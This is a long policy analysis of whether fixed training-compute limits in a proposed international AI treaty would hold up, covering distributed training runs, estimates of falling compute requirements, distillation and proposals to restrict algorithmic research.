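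Later methods also compress what the sites exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of the same name in which participants exchanged changes to the model once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second between data centres across eight sites, compared with 198 for conventional methods.

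DiLoCo saves bandwidth but makes training less compute-efficient. Using it to train at eight sites instead of one weakens the model about as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 sites, Epoch AI estimates that a run would need six times as many operations to match a centralised one, although nobody has tested the method at that scale. A distributed run that stopped at a treaty limit would therefore produce a weaker model than a centralised run that used the same amount of compute.

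Public runs over the internet have so far been small. The totals below are estimates from the 6 × N × D formula.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least eight B200s per participant |
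| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, most with consumer chips |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s |

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind by both compute and model size. They found that it performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much data, but they acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join the run. Each participant therefore had at least about 18 H100-equivalents, enough to need registration under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

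The other two runs of 2026 show that smaller hardware can contribute. *Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis-8B run, in which 330 machines joined and left over 40 days and the network achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised H100 cluster. Orion-100B has more parameters than the others, but its developers stopped training it after about two days because of the cost. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as proof that the system works and not as a finished model. By the developers' measurements, it trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of a normal data centre.

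In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI considers much larger runs technically feasible but doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network as well funded as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

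A treaty limit is easier to reach than the frontier because it is fixed. If runs kept growing twentyfold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^26 around the end of 2027, long before they caught up with the largest centralised runs. Epoch AI estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. With longer training as well, they could carry out runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, a range that includes 10^26. Covenant-72B already used about half the compute that a limit of 10^24 would allow.

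These estimates are for companies and volunteers who have to attract participants. A state that owned the chips would not have to, so Scher and Thiergart think monitors may have to cover even fairly small data centres. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that rules on compute can no longer depend on frontier training needing large, visible clusters, and must be designed with distributed training in mind.

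### What each threshold would need

A practical way to compare the proposed limits is by the size of the site needed to reach each one in 100 days.

| Limit | H100s needed | Power | Value of remote observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Could find almost any single site of this size |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Could find most sites, but a hidden one remains possible |
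| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Unreliable |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Almost none |

With a limit of 10^27, remote observation could therefore make a state fairly confident that its rival had no secret site able to break the limit quickly. At 10^26, the state would also need chip records and human sources to be as confident, particularly because 8,000 H100s could reach that total in a year. At 10^25 and below, states would have to track chips and inspect sites that look like ordinary buildings.

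The lower limits would also apply to many more organisations. Marin, an open research project with ten full-time staff, started a run in August 2026 that should take about three months. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives its size as 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Roughly 800 H100s could do that in three months. Marin publishes its plans and progress, but if it didn't, satellite images would be unlikely to reveal a project of this size.

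A state would need inspections under any of the limits, because a prohibited run could take place at a known site. Suppose a country has a million H100s in declared data centres. In a year they could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations. To show that fewer than 10^26 were unexplained, the country would have to account for 99.2 per cent of its chip-hours, or 99.992 per cent for a limit of 10^24. Inspectors could accept a lower figure if they were sure that unexplained hours at separate sites could not contribute to the same model, but improvements in distributed training make that harder to assume.

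## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Even if inspectors could account for nearly every chip-hour in a rival's country and show that no training run there had passed 10^26 FLOP, the other parties would not know whether the rival lacked the capability they feared. A fixed limit works only if it corresponds to the same capability for as long as the agreement lasts. Published estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. A limit might stay useful for a few years at the low end of that range and for a few months at the high end.

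### Efficiency, effective compute and catch-up progress

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a given capability needs. Most estimates of it include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, because researchers can rarely separate the two. Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" for this reason.

If a capability needs C FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

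compute needed = C / g^t

With g at 3, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

The same gain makes a run of fixed size more capable. Researchers describe this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If g is 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now will have an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP relative to today, so it should produce a model roughly as capable as one trained today with nine times the compute.

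The growth rate of effective compute is higher than g because it also includes the growth of training runs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. Larger training runs account for about fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for efficiency. A treaty limit would stop the runs from growing but would not by itself stop the methods from improving.

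Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. It is the easiest kind of progress to measure, since researchers can look up when the first model reached a score and how much compute later models needed. It may also be faster than progress towards new capabilities, because developers who are catching up know the goal is attainable and can train on the outputs of the model they want to match. The catch-up rate is therefore the right one for a limit meant to keep an existing capability from spreading, but it may exaggerate how quickly a limit meant to stop anyone from reaching a new capability weakens.

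### Two methods and their results

One way to estimate g is to choose a benchmark score and list, in order of release, the models that reach it. The researcher keeps only those that took less compute than every earlier model, plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a line. If the first model took 10^25 FLOP and another took 10^24 eighteen months later, the requirement fell about 4.6-fold a year. This method needs few assumptions, but the line is often fitted to only a handful of models.

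The other way is to write an equation that relates capability to compute and time, then fit it to a whole dataset. This uses many more models, but the wrong equation will give a wrong rate.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the second approach. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss researchers had measured on standard collections of text, and fitted this equation:

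loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Effective parameters and effective data are the actual parameter count and amount of data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's release date. The best-fitting growth rates implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3).

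The claim that compute requirements fall threefold a year usually comes from this result, and Scher and colleagues used that rate in their draft treaty. The result is now dated, because it covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Its interval was also too narrow. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to cover newer models, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on one scale of capability. They then used the equation:

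capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Let k be the amount that capability rises each time training compute is multiplied by e, and let b reflect the quality of a developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the four models in each family in the same way but at different sizes, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

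Small differences in k change the estimate a great deal because k is in an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone implies that compute requirements fall fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family implies a twentyfold fall. Allowing for statistical error within each family, the estimates range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that requirements were not falling. Other choices of method gave central estimates between 2.7 and 20. Fitting lines through the models that needed the least compute gave a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

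Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, used only the line method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He fitted a line for each of several scores on a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, using models from 2023 to 2025 and Epoch AI's compute estimates. The median line showed the compute needed falling sixteenfold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted more showed a fall of nearly sixtyfold.

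The higher figure depends heavily on one outlier. For an index score of 45, Scher's method gives a 30,000-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, which Epoch AI cites as an example of how noisy the method can be. Without that result, the weighted average drops from nearly 60-fold a year to about 25-fold. Scher's forecast for the following year was also lower than his headline figure, at 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

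In a 2026 newsletter article, Epoch AI reviewed these studies and gave a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. This counts all training compute, including post-training. The author, who had worked on some of the earlier estimates, based the guess on his judgement of the same evidence and made no new measurement. He warned that it might change "depending on the day".

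### Estimates since then

One later dataset produces both slow and fast rates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its equation has a separate term for each major developer, to separate field-wide progress from the advantages of particular companies. Between the first and last periods in the data, field-wide progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, which gives a factor of about 3.5 per year.

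They also tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, this minimum fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, or about 6 per year. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000, or about 63 per year. The same dataset can support almost the whole range of published estimates, depending on whether researchers measure average progress or the most efficient model anyone has made.

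Several other estimates are close to the low end. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a rate of 3.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That figure comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

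| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023; pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%), as listed by Epoch AI |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025; shared progress only | About 3.5-fold | Not stated as a yearly rate |
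| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across model families |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on earlier studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| MIRI | Lines through the models with the least compute, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold; forecast of 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%), for the forecast |

### Which way the errors run

The line method tends to overstate g when compute figures are uncertain, because it selects the models that seem to have used the least compute, and these will often be models whose compute has been underestimated. It can also go wrong if the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a careless extrapolation from these two models would imply that the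 compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. The gap reflected a difference between the two companies that existed before either model was released.

Many compute figures are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took token or parameter counts for 16 models from an independent website because the developers had not published them. Their resulting figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, and they acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. Overestimating the compute of older models makes g too high, and overestimating the compute of newer ones makes it too low. Secrecy may also hide some progress, because a closed developer's most efficient model cannot be plotted if nobody outside knows its compute.

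Some of the apparent fall comes from compute that the totals leave out. The fiftyfold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured among major developers runs from Google's Flan-UL2, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and briefly retraining what remained. The Minitron figure covers only the retraining. Training the parent model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 took.

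Whether this is a mistake depends on the counting rule. A treaty that attached the compute total to a model's weights would include the parent's compute and record no saving for Minitron. But if Nvidia had trained a new model on the parent's outputs, the European Commission's rule on distillation would leave out the parent's compute, and most of the saving would count legally. States could also use stronger models trained before the treaty as parents. A high catch-up rate based partly on distillation is therefore a fair warning to negotiators whose counting rule leaves out the parent's compute.

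Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. To measure this effect, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading companies report and once from benchmarks they do not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher, but only by two or three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference could have been due to chance. Tuning probably explains a small part of the measured gains, although this test would miss any skill that helps with benchmarks in general but not with real work.

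Differences in skill between developers can bias an estimate in either direction, because most of the equations assume that all developers have equally good methods at a given date. If the best developers also train the largest models, some of the effect of their skill is attributed to compute, and the estimate of g is too low. The estimate is too high if more skilled developers join the dataset over time, since their skill is then counted as progress. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the figure from one such equation.

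Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, reports that Google DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 needed less than a tenth of the compute that two newer open model families, from 2023, needed to reach the same score on a test of common sense.

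Estimating each developer's advantage separately, as Mertens and colleagues did, removes much of this problem but introduces a bias in the other direction. Their equation treats that advantage as fixed, so it doesn't account for a company that improves its private methods faster than the rest of the field. The figure of 3.5-fold a year for shared progress could therefore understate what one determined rival achieves. The estimates are also low because they miss many improvements in post-training, since companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

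*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a fast and general decline. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, the limits they fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2 per cent. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising. Mertens and colleagues also found faster progress in mathematics, where shared improvements cut the compute requirement by a factor of 11 instead of 7.5.

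A single value of g therefore hides large differences between abilities. These studies do not give separate rates for the abilities negotiators would care about most, such as designing weapons or breaking into computer systems. For general capability, the threefold figure is probably too low because it leaves out post-training, and sixtyfold is probably too high because so much of it depends on one line. The evidence does not narrow the range much further.

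### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Two OpenAI models released five years apart allow a simpler check, because they took almost the same training compute. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the 6 × N × D formula gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, as a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion process each token.

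The exact number of training tokens for gpt-oss-20b is not public, so its training compute has to be estimated from GPU time. *gpt-oss-20b*, a technical summary, gives about 210,000 H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, this comes to 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 answered about 44 per cent of the questions correctly and gpt-oss-20b about 85 per cent. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much extra compute this improvement would have required without more efficient methods. It found an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year, which compounds to a factor of about 37 to 4,300 over the little more than five years between the two models. With the methods of 2020, OpenAI would have needed between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP to train a model that did as well on this test as gpt-oss-20b.

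Some of this gain may not come from training efficiency. The newer model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which uses extra compute each time, and developers had five years to learn what raises MMLU scores. If OpenAI used larger models to generate training data, counting that compute would raise the newer model's total. All of these would make the true rate lower than it appears. But a five-year average could hide much faster progress near the end.

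A second pair of models, which MIRI used to check its own estimate, gives a very different rate. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B, from April 2025, took about 7 × 10^23 and performed better. The compute fell by a factor of 11 in about seven months, or roughly fiftyfold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and Alibaba trained it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, whose compute the total doesn't include. A developer without those larger models could not have achieved the same reduction in the same way.

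Neither pair can establish a general rate, but the comparison with GPT-3 shows the trigger's weakness without the need for a statistical model. A monitor who knew only the number of operations could not have told these two runs apart, although one produced a far more capable model.

### How long a limit of 10^26 would last

Suppose the capability the parties fear needs 10^26 FLOP on the day they sign, and they set the limit there. The formula gives these times for each rate.

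| Yearly fall | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, then a year after signing, a state could train a model with the feared capability using a tenth of the permitted compute. It could declare the run, admit inspectors and show them accurate records, and still comply with the treaty. It could also hide the run more easily, since a run of 10^25 FLOP fits in a much smaller building than one at the treaty's limit.

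A state that used its full allowance could train an even more capable model. A run just below 10^26 FLOP would have an effective compute of about 10^27 at the end of that first year and about 10^28 a year later. Negotiators who chose 10^26 because they had seen what such a run could produce would no longer know what capabilities the limit permitted.

They could allow for this by setting the limit below the level they considered dangerous. If the dangerous capability needs D FLOP at signature and the limit is L, the margin lasts for:

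years = log(D / L) ÷ log(g)

A hundredfold margin lasts from 4.2 years at the threefold rate to 1.1 years at the sixtyfold rate (last column of the table). At twofold a year, the lowest rate in Epoch AI's interval, it would last 6.6 years.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a margin of this kind. It limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but Scher's later forecast puts the rate at twentyfold. At that rate, a run at the limit in October 2026 would match a mid-2025 run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as at the threefold rate. If the forecast is right, efficiency gains have already used up far more of the margin than the draft allowed for, before any country has signed.

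Extrapolating the formula far into the future is risky. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was ratified sixteen years after it was signed. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year for that long, a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 2 × 10^18, which one H100 could perform in under two hours. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn against such extrapolation. Their trend implied an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no gain that large between any models in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

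One reason for doubt is that some methods help large runs more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the standard equation is therefore wrong to assume equal gains at every scale. If so, the compute needed would take longer to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 than from 10^26 to 10^25, and the last column of the table would be too pessimistic.

Even a slower decline would make a fixed training threshold outdated within the lifetime of most treaties. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3 to 60 for the decline, concludes that governments would have to lower a threshold once dangerous models needed less compute than it allowed. If progress continued, small unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train such models, as would a single consumer graphics chip in the extreme case.

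The parties would also find it hard to agree on when their limit had stopped working. A government that believed the compute needed fell threefold a year could reasonably expect a tenfold margin to last two years, while one that believed it fell sixtyfold a year would expect the margin to last seven months. Neither could tell from published models which rate was right. Each government could ask its own companies how much their private methods had improved, but it would have to guess at its rival's progress, because a rival that was well ahead would have no reason to disclose it.

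## Whether efficiency would keep improving if large runs were banned

Every estimate of how fast the compute requirement falls comes from a period when developers could train larger models each year, which a treaty would prevent. If efficiency gains depend on large runs, a fixed compute limit might hold capability at the same level for much longer than past rates suggest. If the gains come mostly from better data, copied models and small experiments, they would continue under the treaty at almost the past rate and keep weakening the limit.

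### Why a limit could slow progress

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the past decade's efficiency gains to particular inventions. They trained small language models, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components gave a small efficiency gain that did not grow with scale. A newer way of encoding word order, for instance, made training 1.44 times as efficient. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes gives a 3.4-fold improvement, but a model with all four was only 1.3 times as efficient as one with none.

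Two larger changes accounted for most of the progress. The first was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier tokens, while a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. The second was a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that large models built this way were trained on too little data, and that developers should increase parameters and data at about the same rate.

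Both changes improve efficiency more in larger runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, from the first version of the paper, as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A revised version gives 7.9-fold at 10^15 FLOP. Its curves imply that each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of large runs in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from all the inventions together. The two large changes account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

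If this is right, part of the efficiency gain that researchers attributed to new methods came from a few old methods that became more effective as runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much, using the paper's first version. It estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen 155-fold, or about half as many doublings, if every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute requirement falls tenfold each year. With half as many doublings, it would fall about threefold each year, and a hundredfold safety margin would last four years instead of two.

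A limit might also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers who can't run large ones may discard it. Those researchers can also mistakenly keep a method that works only at small scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

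### How far the small experiments can be stretched

The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. The first version of the paper extrapolated the results to 10^23 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. Epoch AI objects that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales, in which case a line fitted to tiny models would be weak evidence about large ones.

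The revised version stops about one order of magnitude earlier but is still fragile, because the result depends on the difference between two exponents, one for how quickly loss falls with compute in transformers and the other for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if this difference were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still passed through the loss they measured at 10^16 FLOP. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

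Researchers under a treaty would also start from transformers, while the growing efficiency advantage is over LSTMs. For one sequence of ever larger models, Gundlach and colleagues show that efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. The past rate is therefore a poor guide to what researchers would achieve from the methods they have when the treaty is signed.

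The growth of training runs also cannot directly explain why a newer model matches an older one with less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b far outperformed GPT-3 with about the same training compute, though data from larger models may have helped. Evidently, some of the progress did not require the model itself to be larger.

### Better data

Better data is probably a large part of that source. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy tests, the newest dataset improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the oldest, while the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset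 drew on much more of the web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

All of these gains appeared in runs far below any proposed treaty limit. Improving the data and the recipe together raised efficiency about 1.57-fold a year. If efficiency improved only at that rate under a treaty, a tenfold margin would last about five years. But Patel and Han left out several important sources of improvement, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and new material written by experts.

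Filtering may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that poor data hurts small models because their capacity is limited, while large models can learn from almost any data. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it during training. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much further selection can help. If these points hold, the gains from filtering would be greatest in the small runs that a strict treaty still allowed, and would eventually run out.

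Epoch AI gives two further reasons for attributing efficiency gains to data. Developers spend billions of dollars on it, and capabilities improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little. The second reason is the closest available evidence of what would happen under a limit on training compute, but it is weak because developers could still experiment at very large scale that year.

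### What distillation can and cannot do

Distillation can cut compute much more sharply. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of the stronger model it learned from, with about 3 per cent of the compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes to distillation most of the fall in the cost of running models at a given level of ability.

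Distillation saves a lot of compute because the most compute-intensive work was already done in training the teacher. The student learns from worked examples of what the teacher can do, so it needs less data and fewer parameters to learn the same thing. But the teacher can't supply examples of what it cannot do. If the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce that model's abilities, but it does not make greater abilities available for the same 10^25 FLOP.

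A developer can make the student somewhat better than the teacher by training it on only the teacher's best answers. If the teacher solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the developer can train the student on the successful attempt, and the student may then solve such problems regularly. This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but the teacher must still succeed occasionally.

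A treaty that exempts existing models therefore leaves them available as teachers for new ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a company could keep running a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and, if inspectors approved, use its outputs to train a new model with just under 10^24 FLOP. With a saving like DistilBERT's, the new model could match one trained conventionally with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The saving for a modern general-purpose model might be quite different.

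Distillation is a limited threat to a treaty meant to stop anyone from surpassing the best existing model, and the threat should weaken with time because the treaty would allow few stronger models to distill from. It could defeat a treaty meant to stop a rival from catching up with the leader, because the rival could distill the leader's model without breaking the rules. The rival would need only enough access to that model to collect its answers.

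### Discoveries that take little compute

Researchers also need compute to find new methods, so a strict enough limit might slow their discovery. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each, he added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the speed of the hardware.

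| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the published experiments | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Transformer | Compares tokens directly | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up that comparison | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among chips | Negligible | 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

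About half of the innovations would have been possible if each research project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s. A quarter took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't need a full training run to test. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

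The transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the past decade's progress, took little compute to discover. One H100 could repeat all the experiments in the transformer entry in about 28 hours, and they used 250 times less compute than the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval. The transformer's advantage was already sixfold at small scale. A limit would have reduced what developers gained from the transformer without preventing its discovery.

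Barnett's totals are lower than the compute researchers used, because papers seldom report failed experiments and researchers often leave large-scale tests to others. He also left out post-training and the private methods of closed companies. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would use it more carefully. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap near that level might then slow progress.

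His caps apply to all the computing a researcher does in a given period. The treaty proposals are much looser because they limit each training run separately. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 10^25 in all, and none would reach the draft treaty's threshold for approval.

### AI systems as researchers

Existing models might also do some of the research. Under a limit on training, they could still propose changes, write code and run small experiments. It is unclear whether this work would speed itself up. Epoch AI describes the usual way of modelling this, which is to estimate how much efficiency rises when the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement in the models doing the research makes the next one come faster, but if it less than doubles, the process slows down. Published estimates fall both above and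 below a doubling.

Many of these estimates assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, and a higher rate would make acceleration more likely. But they also treat all past progress as the result of research, when some of it may have come from larger training runs, which would make acceleration less likely. The Epoch AI article concludes that runaway acceleration is less likely than its writer previously thought, but does not rule it out.

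Automated researchers might be well suited to improving data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that many past improvements in data are the kind such systems could find by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

This makes the date of signing important. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research, because such a model could find methods efficient enough to offset the limits on hardware. If such a model already existed, they say, the treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

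### The case for restricting research

The evidence suggests that a limit on large runs would slow efficiency gains but not stop them. Scher and colleagues think even slower gains would eventually defeat the limit, so their draft restricts research as well. They give three reasons. Steady progress would force inspectors to watch smaller and smaller clusters, until even ordinary home computers became dangerous. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the compute requirement about sevenfold at once, which would take two years at the usual rate. Finally, an approach unlike today's might need far less compute from the start.

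The list of approved methods is the part of this plan closest to a practical test. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors read the code to confirm that it uses only listed methods. The technical body decides which methods are listed, and it can approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run. Its director can immediately change which research is restricted if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

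Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protection to detect research that never reaches an inspected run. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a declared run, that would be evidence of forbidden research elsewhere.

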